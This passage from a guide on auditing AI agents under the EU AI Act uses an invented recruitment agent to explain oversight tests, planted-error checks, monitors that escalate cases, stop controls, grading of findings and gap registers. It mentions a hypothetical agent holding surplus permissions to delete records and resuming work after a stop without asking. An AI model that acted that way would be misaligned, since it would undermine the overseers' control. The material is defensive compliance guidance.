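Trade secrets justify less secrecy than companies sometimes claim. Verma and colleagues note that some companies deliberately use trade secrets to keep outside auditors away from models and data. An assessor of the recruitment agent needs the prompt that set the ranking criteria but rarely needs the model itself. A confidentiality agreement or a supervised reading on the company's premises is usually enough to protect the prompt. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the draft logging standards by the German technical association VDE, ISO/IEC 24970 would allow outside access only to recipients who have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. If a supplier refuses access even on those terms, the assessor should record which claims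 remain unchecked.

Overhead is a weaker objection. Nian and colleagues report that a system that checked every tool call and wrote a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Dai and colleagues' outside log took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, which is manageable for text. Staff time is likely to be a larger expense, because somebody has to maintain the connections between systems and investigate the differences.

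The sensible compromise for the invented agent is to record every letter, booking, deletion and permission change in full, and to keep less detail about steps that only read data. The second source, the mail server, can keep even less, because checking whether letters had approval requires only the time, sender, recipient and a fingerprint of the text.

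## Checking human oversight

Complete approval records can prove that a recruiter approved every rejection letter, but not that the recruiter read the applications first. To find out whether human oversight works, the assessor has to test the people and their working conditions as well as the software.

### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

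As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it in a safe state

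For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. This two-person requirement does not apply to recruitment.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, although the causes of poor oversight often lie with the deployer. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many applications each recruiter has to review.

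The article also lacks a measure of effectiveness. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers catch errors. They note that checklists take little effort, but oversight that does not work can pass them. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Because experiments take time and expertise, they suggest using them where a checklist leaves doubt. For example, if an agent proposes 900 rejections a month, a checklist item confirming that staff received training leaves considerable doubt about whether they catch its errors.

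### Approval, supervision and review

People can oversee an agent before, during or after its actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop" for roughly these three forms.

| Form | What the person does | Suitable actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before (in the loop) | Decides each case | Hard to reverse, and able to wait | Becomes routine when there are many cases |
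| Supervision during (on the loop) | Watches and intervenes | Slow enough to interrupt before serious harm | Attention fades when little goes wrong |
| Review afterwards (over the loop) | Examines samples and totals | Fast, numerous and easy to reverse | Comes too late to prevent the harm |

Supervision works only if someone can notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent before the damage is permanent. A rejection letter can't be unsent, so the hypothetical recruitment agent needs approval before it sends one. Interview bookings are easier to undo, so supervision is reasonable as long as the agent doesn't book too quickly. A company can also make an action easier to reverse, for instance by having the mail server hold approved letters overnight so that a recruiter can withdraw one the next morning. Human oversight doesn't work for an action that is too fast to interrupt and impossible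 to reverse, so the company should slow such actions down or remove the agent's permission to take them.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the types of human involvement, argues that well-run supervision may protect people better than nominal participation in every decision. Other standards are narrower, such as the Australian Government's criterion AGT.1.2, which requires oversight in the loop or on the loop. An agency that only reviewed results afterwards would not meet it.

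Later review is still necessary because some faults can't be seen in individual cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, which often uses data collected over days or weeks. A recruiter might find each of 50 rejections defensible without noticing that the agent rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones.

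### Five conditions and a check for each

According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, a human in the loop is weak evidence of oversight unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. An assessor can check these three conditions, and also whether the person understands the system and has a working control for correcting it.

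| Condition | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is told what matters | Compare the review screen with the full application for 20 proposals | The screen leaves out evidence in the applicant's favour |
| The reviewer understands it | Ask each recruiter to explain several proposals and say what would make them wrong | The recruiter can only repeat the score |
| The reviewer has time | Time some careful reviews and multiply by the monthly volume | The work needs more hours than the company provides |
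| The reviewer has authority | Follow recent overrides to their outcome | A manager reinstated the rejections or criticised the recruiter |
| The reviewer has a control that works | Override and stop the agent in a test copy | Letters or bookings continue |

People often misunderstand scores. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes systems that convert the CV and the job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar the two lists are. A recruiter who reads a similarity of 0.82 as an 82% chance that the candidate will do the job well has misinterpreted the output, even if the screen displays it clearly.

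The assessor can first calculate whether reviewers have enough time. In the invented example, the two recruiters have 30 hours a month between them to review 900 proposed rejections, or two minutes for each. If both had to read every application, each recruiter would have one minute per application. If the assessor timed 20 careful reviews and found that they took five minutes on average, the month's work would need 75 hours, and the company would have to find another 45 hours or reduce the number of proposals. The assessor can also check the approval log, because an average of two minutes could include hundreds of approvals that took five seconds.

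The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests setting a maximum workload per shift for operators and giving them no other duties during oversight. It also recommends that they be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that operators may not use their authority to override a system because they worry that it will turn out to be right. The assessor should therefore check what discourages the recruiter from overriding. If approving takes one click but overriding requires a written justification, a recruiter who is behind schedule has a reason to approve.

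### The timed stop test

The assessor runs this test on a copy of the system with invented applicants. While the agent books a long series of interviews, the assessor introduces a visible fault, such as bookings for the wrong vacancy, at a time the recruiter doesn't know in advance. The assessor then records when the recruiter notices the fault, when they press stop, when the agent begins its last new action and when the last unfinished action ends.

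Recording only how quickly the software stops can be misleading. Suppose the hypothetical agent makes a booking every two seconds, and the recruiter takes 90 seconds to notice the fault and 10 more to find the control. The agent stops one second later, after making about 50 wrong bookings. A requirement that the agent stop within one or two seconds would limit only the last of these delays. A warning when bookings look unusual, or a limit on bookings per minute, would prevent far more of the wrong bookings.

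The assessor also checks the calendar, the mail server and the applicant database to see whether each action under way when the agent was stopped was completed, cancelled or left half finished. A half-finished booking may have reserved the interviewer's time without informing the applicant. Stopping the agent does not empty the mail server's queue, so letters may still be waiting there, and a sub-agent may carry on with its own task.

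Article 14 calls for a halt "in a safe state", so the provider should define that state before the test. For the invented agent, it could mean that no further letters go out, every booking is either complete or cancelled, and the recruiter receives a list of unfinished work. Letting a two-step booking finish can be safer than interrupting it. The assessor should then restart the agent to check whether it resumes the old queue without asking, as it may do.

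### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias affects what people look for. If a screen shows "reject: insufficient experience", a recruiter may search the CV for the gap and overlook relevant experience under an unfamiliar job title. Researchers first described the effect in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

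*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the recruitment example. In it, 528 participants recruited online completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four were equally qualified, two of them white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the simulated AI recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time.

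Some participants took a test of unconscious associations before screening, which raised their selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job by 13%. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports this as a 13% drop in bias, which is a broader claim than the paper's result. The participants were not professional recruiters and were not accountable to real applicants, so the 90% is not an estimate for the two recruiters in the invented company. But the study shows that people who choose fairly on their own may stop doing so when they see biased advice.

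Professionals also miss errors. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 participants 40 heart recordings to classify as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, although 37.5% were final-year medical students. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked about changes.

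Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, which is a common proposal for reducing automation bias. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so random guessing would have corrected 50% of its errors. The participants who classified first corrected 52%, and the others corrected 65%.

Training does not solve the problem either. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. Half received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the other half received unmodified advice. The group given errors scored 73.3% on average and the other group 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% of each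 group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Some results are more encouraging. In the heart study, once the AI began to fail, participants using it still did better than the AI alone, although worse than participants working without it. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a medical model's responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the model caught most of these errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall.

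*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. None of these rates can therefore predict how well a particular company's reviewers will perform, but they are a good reason to measure those reviewers' performance.

### What an override rate can and cannot reveal

Companies commonly report how often their staff overrule an AI system because the number is easy to collect, but it doesn't show what share of the system's mistakes the staff catch. Suppose recruiters overrule 18 of a hiring agent's 900 proposals in a month, or 2%. The agent may have made 18 mistakes and the recruiters caught them all, or it may have made 90 and they caught only one in five.

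If *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong proposals that reviewers overrule, and *f* the share of correct proposals that they overrule by mistake, then:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The rate at which reviewers overrule an agent depends on how often the agent is wrong, how often reviewers catch its errors, and how often they overrule correct proposals, so the rate alone cannot determine all three. A low rate can occur with a good agent and careful reviewers, or with a poor agent and careless ones. A high rate does not prove good review, because reviewers may be overruling correct proposals. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms by Hoffman and colleagues, in which managers who made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations made worse hires on average.

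### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An assessor can measure the missing number *d* by adding known errors to the reviewers' work. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes this test to executives who rely on human oversight. The EDPS checklist includes regularly planting anomalies and recording accuracy and speed. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, lists a "forced error" among its awareness measures.

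For the invented agent, the assessor could write 40 applications that meet all the job's stated requirements and attach a proposal to reject each one. Two experienced recruiters from outside the team should first agree that every proposal is wrong. The assessor then spreads these applications across a normal month, along with 40 invented applications that the agent would be right to reject. The second set shows how often the team's recruiters overrule correct proposals, and makes it harder for them to spot an error just because the CV looks invented. The team's recruiters should know that they will be tested but not when. Reviewing the 80 extra applications takes 2 hours and 40 minutes at the usual pace, which the company should add to the review time.

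Suppose the recruiters catch 26 of the 40 errors, or 65%. With so few cases, chance could have raised or lowered the result considerably. A standard way to calculate the 95% interval is Wilson's formula, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of errors and *z* = 1.96:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 40, this gives 0.637 ± 0.142, or about 50% to 78%.

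The assessor can now use the override rate to estimate how many errors the recruiters missed. If all 18 overrides in the example were correct and the recruiters catch 65% of errors, the agent made about 28 wrong proposals, and about 10 applicants were wrongly rejected. The interval for the catch rate gives a range of 23 to 36 wrong proposals. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, which the assessor should check by planting several kinds of error. The recruiters might have caught 19 of 20 misread qualifications but only 7 of 20 proposals that penalised a career break. The overall rate would still be 65%, but the company would need to address the career-break errors specifically. Results for each recruiter can also show problems that the overall rate hides.

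### What pass mark to set, and who should set it

Neither Article 14 nor the EDPS checklist specifies a detection rate. A company can derive one from the number of wrongful rejections it is prepared to defend. The table assumes a limit of nine wrongful rejections a month, or 1% of the hypothetical agent's proposals.

| Proposals that are wrong | Number a month | Catch rate needed to let through no more than 9 |
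|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 50% |
| 5% | 45 | 80% |
| 10% | 90 | 90% |

If separate testing shows that 5% of the agent's proposals are wrong, the recruiters fail, because even the upper end of their interval, 78%, is below the required 80%. To pass clearly, they would need to catch at least 37 out of 40, which would put the whole interval above 80%. If the error rate is 2%, their catch rate of 65% looks sufficient, but the lower end of the interval is right at the limit, so a larger test would be wise. Improving the agent may be easier than improving the reviewers. According to the EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is unfit for use until its operators have fixed it.

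The pass mark should also limit how many correct proposals the recruiters overrule, because otherwise they could score 100% by overruling everything. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight may count as successful if people and AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. To check the second condition, the assessor can have the recruiters judge a similar set of applications without the agent's proposals. If they recognise 85% of the qualified applicants that way but only 65% when the agent proposes rejecting them, the agent is making their judgement worse.

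The assessor should not choose the mark, because deciding how many people may wrongly lose a chance at a job is a value judgement. The head of recruitment should not choose it alone either, because they benefit from the time saved. In the invented company, the compliance manager could propose a mark after consulting recruiters and representatives of staff and applicants, and a board member could approve it before the test. The provider's instructions should state any minimum on which its own risk assessment depends. It would be better for a harmonised standard to set the mark, so that employers could not each choose their own level of acceptable harm, but a single percentage for all high-risk systems would ignore differences in how often they make errors and how much harm each error does.

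### Can oversight keep pace with agents?

Many critics think that better tests will only confirm that human oversight of agents cannot work. If the number of proposals rose tenfold, the invented company's recruiters would need 300 hours a month to review them at two minutes each, and an agent that acts within seconds leaves no time for review. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) do not conclude that oversight is hopeless, but they argue that the problem worsens with use, because extended reliance on AI erodes the skills that overseers need. They want developers to treat overseers' needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities, and organisations to counteract the loss of skill.

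Better agents may not improve human oversight. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study of "falling asleep at the wheel" in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better.

One reply is to review a sample thoroughly. If the company reviewed only 10% of the 900 proposals, the same 30 hours would allow 20 minutes for each. With an error rate of 5%, a random sample of 90 has a 99% chance of containing at least one error that reviewers could catch, but about 40 wrong proposals would go through unreviewed. Sampling works well for monitoring reversible actions and checking the reviewers' work, but it can't replace approval of rejections.

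Restricting irreversible actions does more for individual applicants, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Neely's *Human oversight wears out the overseer* (2026) recommends asking people for approval less often, naming a few kinds of action that always require a person's decision, and having another system also check the agent's work. These measures slow agents down. The delay matters little in recruitment, where an applicant can wait a day for a letter, but it may rule out agents in work such as stopping a cyberattack.

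The most ambitious approach is to have automated monitors check everything and escalate doubtful cases to people. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received AI advice that was wrong in three of six cases. Half also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on scores from three other models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both aids together, so the traffic light's separate contribution is unknown.

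When people review only the cases a monitor escalates, they can't catch the errors it misses. Suppose a monitor flags 135 of the invented agent's 900 proposals, including 80% of the wrong ones. The recruiters would have 13 minutes for each flagged proposal and might catch 90% of the errors they saw. Overall, they would catch 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the errors, compared with 65% now. If the monitor flagged only 60% of the errors, they would catch 54%, which is worse than now even though they would have more time for each proposal. An assessor should therefore plant errors both before and after the monitor, and recruiters should still review some of the proposals the monitor clears.

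## Grading findings and recording gaps

The checks on the invented recruitment agent found five surplus permissions and 2 decisions out of 59 that nobody could reconstruct from the records. In the same checks, two recruiters caught 26 of 40 planted errors. The assessor must now decide which requirements the agent fails, how serious each failure is, and what the company must do before each failure counts as fixed.

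### Five possible results

| Result | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The evidence supports every claim in the requirement | The agent has a named owner, who knows about it |
| Partly met | Some claims hold and others fail | The documentation lists 9 of 14 permissions |
| Not met | The evidence shows that the requirement fails altogether | Nobody can stop the agent |
| Not applicable | The situation that the requirement covers does not arise | A rule on sub-agents, for an agent that has none |
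| Not assessed | The requirement applies, but the assessor lacks the evidence to judge it | The supplier refuses to show its logs |

A grade of "partly met" helps the company plan its repairs, but the assessor still records a nonconformity. CMMC, the US cybersecurity scheme for defence contractors, gives partial credit for only two requirements (eCFR, *§ 170.24 CMMC Scoring Methodology*). One is multi-factor login, where a contractor loses three points instead of five if it requires this for remote and privileged users but not everyone else.

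"Not applicable" and "not assessed" must never count as met, because neither shows that the agent meets the requirement. Suppose a standard has 25 requirements. An agent meets 18, 3 do not apply, and the assessor could not check the other 4. The accurate result is 18 of 22 applicable requirements met and 4 not assessed. Counting every requirement that the agent did not fail as met would incorrectly give 25 of 25.

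CMMC treats "not applicable" as "met". This has little effect on its scores, since contractors lose points only for requirements they fail, but it is a bad model for AI agents. If an agent had no sub-agents when it was assessed, the requirements on sub-agents would count as met, and they would still appear to be met if the company added sub-agents a month later. The assessor should give a reason for every "not applicable" and name the missing evidence for every "not assessed".

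### Major and minor nonconformities

Auditors of management systems grade nonconformities as major or minor under ISO/IEC 17021-1. A major nonconformity affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one does not. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can count as a major one if they indicate a systemic failure.

The auditor has to establish that a requirement is unmet before grading a finding. European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, faulted a certifier whose definitions skipped this step (*Question 39.1 Findings classification*, 2020). The standard also forbids auditors from recording a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement", a label that would not require the client to act.

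The grade determines what happens to the certificate. The certifier must verify that the client has fixed a major nonconformity before it grants certification. If it cannot verify this within six months of the end of the main audit, it has to repeat that audit, as European Accreditation's *Question 36.14 Corrections and corrective actions* (2018) explains. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the client's plan to fix it, and checks at the next audit whether the client carried out the plan.

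A company can therefore receive a certificate while still failing a requirement. European Accreditation's *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity* describes a case in which the Dutch accreditation council objected to this. A company's management review had left out two topics required by ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. The company added them to its template and promised to use the new version the following year, and the certifier issued the certificate. The council argued that the certifier had certified a client after showing that the client did not comply. The reply was that the standard deliberately allows minor nonconformities to be closed conditionally. That reading of the standard is correct, but the complaint is still a useful warning to buyers that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't mean the company met every requirement on the day it was issued.

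### No minor category in EU law

Under the AI Act, a provider that knows its high-risk system fails even one requirement in Section 2 cannot truthfully sign the declaration of conformity, even if the gap is small and the provider has a good plan to close it. According to the European Commission's *Article 47* page, the declaration must state that the system meets those requirements.

There is some room for judgement, but only about whether the requirement is met. Article 14, for instance, requires oversight measures to be appropriate and proportionate, so a provider may argue that a simple stop control is enough for a slow agent, but not that an inadequate control is only a minor breach.

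The law provides for repairs once a system is on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider with reason to think that its system does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. According to the Commission's *Article 44* page, a notified body that finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements can set the provider a deadline to correct it. If the provider misses the deadline, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, taking proportionality into account. These provisions allow time to repair a system, but they do not let a provider declare conformity before the work is finished.

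### The gap register

The register lists every requirement that the system does not fully meet. It should also list any requirements the assessor could not check, along with who is responsible for getting the evidence. The entry below covers the invented agent's surplus permissions.

| Field | What it contains | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The standard's own wording, with clause and version | The agent holds only the permissions that its task needs |
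| Finding | What is wrong, in one sentence | The agent holds five permissions that its task does not need, including one to delete candidate records |
| Evidence | What the assessor saw, where, when and how much of it | Live access settings on the first day: 14 permissions, 9 of them declared |
| Severity | The grade and the reason for it | Major, because a deletion may be irreversible and needs no approval |
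| Owner | A named person with the power to make the change | The head of IT, who approves permissions |
| Interim measure | What limits the harm for now, and until when | The database refuses all deletions by the agent until IT has removed the right |
| Remedy | The repair, and the change that prevents a repeat | Remove the five permissions; require a written reason for each new one |
| Deadline | A date for each part of the remedy | Removal within a day; new procedure within 30 days |
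| Closing evidence | What will show that the remedy worked | A failed deletion attempt, and a review of permissions granted over the next two months |

Findings need careful wording because the people who repair the fault may never meet the assessor. GHTF's *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012), written by medical device regulators and manufacturers, advises auditors to make each finding understandable by itself, support it with specific evidence and identify the exact requirement. "Permissions too broad, see log" does none of these. GHTF also tells auditors to combine repeated failures of one requirement into a single finding, unless they concern different aspects of it. The five permissions therefore belong in one entry, but a failure to meet a separate requirement to declare all permissions needs its own.

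The register is a working document for the people making repairs. A published statement may contain a shorter version, such as the gap table in Microsoft's assessment of its toolkit.

### From finding to closure

A correction repairs the fault the assessor found, and a corrective action removes its cause. Removing an agent's surplus permissions is a correction. If the agent had them because an engineer added it to an administrators' group during installation, the corrective action is to change how the company installs agents. Otherwise, the next agent will have the same permissions. Once the company knows the cause, it can also check for the same fault elsewhere, in this case in every other agent in that group.

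The assessor then checks the correction by trying to delete an invented record with the agent's credentials. The corrective action takes longer to check because the assessor has to wait for new permissions to examine. The Dutch certifier Brand Compliance verifies the effectiveness of remedies for minor nonconformities no later than the next audit, but expects clients with a major nonconformity to complete every step, including their own check, before the auditor verifies the result. Someone other than the owner should close the entry, since the owner has an interest in closing it.

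#### Interim measures

An interim measure is acceptable if it reduces the harm immediately, somebody has tested it, and it has an owner and an expiry date. The requirement stays "not met" in the register until the full remedy works. For the missed errors, the company could have a second recruiter review every proposed rejection before a letter goes out. An email reminding the recruiters to be careful would not qualify, because nobody could show that it reduced the harm. If nobody can stop the agent, the only sensible interim measure is to switch it off or remove its power to act until somebody can.

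CMMC makes a similar distinction. It counts a requirement with a temporary deficiency as met if an operational plan shows progress in correcting the deficiency, but a requirement that the contractor has not implemented remains "not met" even with a plan. Contractors with certain open requirements can hold a conditional status for up to 180 days, according to *Subpart 204.75* of the US defence procurement rules. The scheme is under review, and the Department of War's *About CMMC* page reports that the department suspended CMMC's second phase on 13 July 2026, though the self-assessment requirements remain in force.

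#### Who may accept the remaining risk

Some risk remains even after a system meets every requirement. The European Commission's *Article 9* page states that the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must be judged acceptable. VDE assigns this judgement to the provider, which must not put the system on the market if it finds the risk unacceptable.

The decision belongs to a named person in the company who has authority over both the activity and the money needed to make it safer. The assessor should not make it, because they would later have to assess their own decision, and neither should the engineer who would otherwise have to do the repair. In the invented company, the head of recruitment could accept a small risk of double-booked interviews, but a board member should decide on wrongful rejections, as with the pass mark for the recruiters.

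An AI provider cannot meet a requirement in Section 2 by signing a risk acceptance. Medical device regulation is more flexible. GHTF considers a nonconformity resolved if the manufacturer releases the faulty device under a concession with adequate technical and scientific justification.

Article 9 also affects the choice of remedy. It calls for eliminating or reducing risks through design as far as technically feasible, then for safeguards against risks that cannot be eliminated, and then for information and, where appropriate, training. VDE finds no order of priority in the article and attributes it to standards such as EN 18228, but the article's wording already suggests one. The provider should therefore try to make the agent propose fewer wrong rejections before relying on another training course to address the recruiters' missed errors.

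### CEDAR-42001 and requirements that are barely met

A gap register has no entries for requirements that a company only just meets. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, June 2026) proposes a method for finding these too. The method uses evidence from ISO/IEC 42001 audits and is intended for AI that controls physical equipment, such as robots and driverless cars.

Surve and colleagues divide the standard into 159 questions. For each one, the assessor reviews the evidence and records how far the company satisfies the requirement, how widely it applies the practice and how serious a failure would be. Software then checks 26 rules in a fixed order, and the first that fits determines the result: conformity, opportunity for improvement, minor nonconformity, major nonconformity or not assessed.

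The second stage leaves that result unchanged and adds a diagnosis:

- **Location:** the assessor assigns the finding to governance or to one of seven layers of the system, from physical movement to human supervision.
- **Maturity:** the assessor gives scores from 0 to 4 for traceability, consistent operation, monitoring, improvement and coordination across layers. The software converts these into one of five levels: Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Managed or Optimized.
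- **Limiting weakness:** the software identifies the score or rule that keeps the practice from reaching the next level.
- **Distance to target:** the software compares the level with a target, which is higher where a failure would do more damage.
- **Next action:** this depends on the result. A nonconformity leads to a corrective action, for example, and missing evidence to a request for it.

The researchers applied the method to the public record of an accident in October 2023. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. The car's control after the collision and the company's communication about the accident both received major nonconformities and the lowest maturity level. But the limiting weakness was improvement for the car's control and monitoring for the company's communication, so the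 two need different repairs despite having the same grades.

The same case shows how counting unassessed questions as met can inflate a score. Surve and colleagues could assess only 51 of the 159 questions from the public record, and they found nonconformities on 50 of those. If they had counted the other 108 as met, Cruise would have scored 69%.

The main trial used Meridian Robotics, an invented operator of mobile robots with a deliberately uneven set of documents. Of the 159 results, 143 (90%) were conforming, 8 were minor nonconformities, 7 were major nonconformities and 1 was an opportunity for improvement. Despite the high share of conforming results, the major nonconformities would be enough to hold up a certificate.

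Only 49 of the 143 conforming practices (34%) reached the "High" assurance category, which requires an average score of at least 2.5 across monitoring, improvement and coordination. With other thresholds and ways of combining the scores, the share ranged from 22% to 46%. An average can hide a low score, so a practice with scores of 4, 4 and 0 would qualify as High. When the researchers also required every score to be at least 2, six of the 49 practices no longer qualified.

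These figures don't measure how common the gap is in real companies, since the researchers invented the company and chose the thresholds. The software always gives the same result for the same codes, but nobody has tested whether two assessors would code the same evidence the same way. The limiting weakness is still worth adding to an ordinary gap register. If the recruitment company has a sound procedure for approving permissions but never checks which permissions its agents hold, it needs regular monitoring, and a better-written procedure will not help.

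### Grading the recruitment agent's findings

The definitions in ISO/IEC 17021-1 are for management systems. An assessor can adapt them to an agent by grading a nonconformity as major if it raises serious doubt that the control achieves its purpose.

| Finding in the invented example | Defensible grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Five surplus permissions, including deletion of records | Major | The agent could remove an applicant before any recruiter decides, and destroy the evidence |
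| 2 of 59 decisions untraceable | Minor, if both have a single cause that the company can fix | The records explain the other 57 |
| 26 of 40 planted errors caught | Major, if 5% of the agent's proposals are wrong | Recruiters would miss about 16 wrongful rejections a month, against a limit of nine |

Assessors might disagree about whether to grade the permissions as minor. IT can remove them in minutes, but a fault that is easy to repair can still be serious. The logs show no deletions, though they are weak evidence that nothing happened, since two of the 59 decisions could not be explained from them.

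Assessors are more likely to disagree about traceability, because the sample is consistent with a true failure rate of about 10%. An assessor who is satisfied that one logging outage caused both gaps can reasonably grade the finding as minor. If engineers have been overwriting prompts without keeping the old versions, the company does not control the process and the finding should be major.

The oversight finding depends on a measurement of the agent's error rate from outside the test. Without one, the assessor has only the estimate based on the recruiters' overrides, which is about 10 missed errors a month, with a range of 5 to 18. The limit of nine falls within that range, so a cautious assessor could record "not assessed" and ask for a larger test, although the company should add the second reviewer in the meantime. Assessors may also disagree about whether the provider or the employer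 is at fault.

Written rules for grading can reduce such differences. GHTF introduced a scale from 1 to 5 because regulators and auditors were grading similar problems differently. A finding starts at 3 if the clause directly affects the safety or performance of the device, and at 1 if the effect is indirect. The grade rises by one if the problem appeared in either of the two previous audits of the same sub-clause, by one if there is no documented procedure, and by one if a faulty device reached the market. GHTF records a total of 6 as 5. The rules make the arithmetic consistent, but an auditor still chooses which clause applies, and that choice alone can change the grade by two points.

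### Why an average score misleads

The Agentic Trust Framework has 25 requirements, one of which is a manual stop that works in under a second. An agent that meets the other 24 scores 96%, even if nobody can stop it. Averaging gives a missing stop control the same weight as a missing entry in a list of capabilities, so good results elsewhere can make up for it.

Giving important requirements more weight does not solve the problem. If the stop control counted five times as much as any other requirement, the agent would still score 24 out of 29, or 83%. A percentage also encourages the company to make the easiest repairs first. The company could raise the score from 76% to 96% by completing five missing documents, without fixing the stop control.

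For conditional status, CMMC requires a weighted score of at least 80%, but CustomsMobile's *§ 170.21*, a copy of the regulation, also restricts which requirements may remain open. At the second level, which has 110 requirements, a contractor that fails only one five-point requirement scores 105 out of 110, or 95%, but does not qualify for conditional status.

An assessment of an agent needs the same kind of list. For the invented recruitment agent, the list should require that the agent can be stopped, that it gets approval before rejecting any candidate, and that it cannot delete candidate records. An agent that fails any of these requirements fails the assessment, whatever percentage of all the requirements it meets. The company and the assessor should agree on the list when they set the scope, before either knows which requirements the agent will fail.

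## Writing a conformance statement and reading one critically

The people who repair the system work from the gap register. Customers, insurers and the public usually see only a conformance statement, a signed or published claim about what was assessed, against which version of which standard, and with what result. They can't interview the recruiters or check the access settings, so they depend on what the writer chose to include.

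### What a statement must contain

| Item | What to write | What readers cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Object and version | The system's name, with the versions of its model, prompts and tools | Whether the assessor examined the system they are about to use |
| Standard and version | Title, version number and, for agents, the autonomy level | Which requirements applied |
| Scope and exclusions | Everything inside the boundary, and a reason for each omission | Whether anyone looked at the riskiest tool |
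| Assessor | Name, employer, who paid and how independent they were | Whether the assessor had a reason to be lenient |
| Methods | Documents read, tests run and sample sizes | Whether "met" depends on a test or on a manual |
| Date | When the assessor collected the evidence, and the date of issue | How old the evidence is |
| Result for each requirement | Met, partly met, not met, not applicable or not assessed | Which failures a good total conceals |
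| Open gaps | Severity, interim measure and deadline | What can still go wrong |
| Validity | The date or change that ends the statement | Whether it still applies |
| Signature | Name, position and contact address | Who will answer for a mistake |

ISO/IEC 17050-1, the international standard for suppliers' own declarations of conformity, requires many of the same details, including any limits on validity, but not a result for each requirement.

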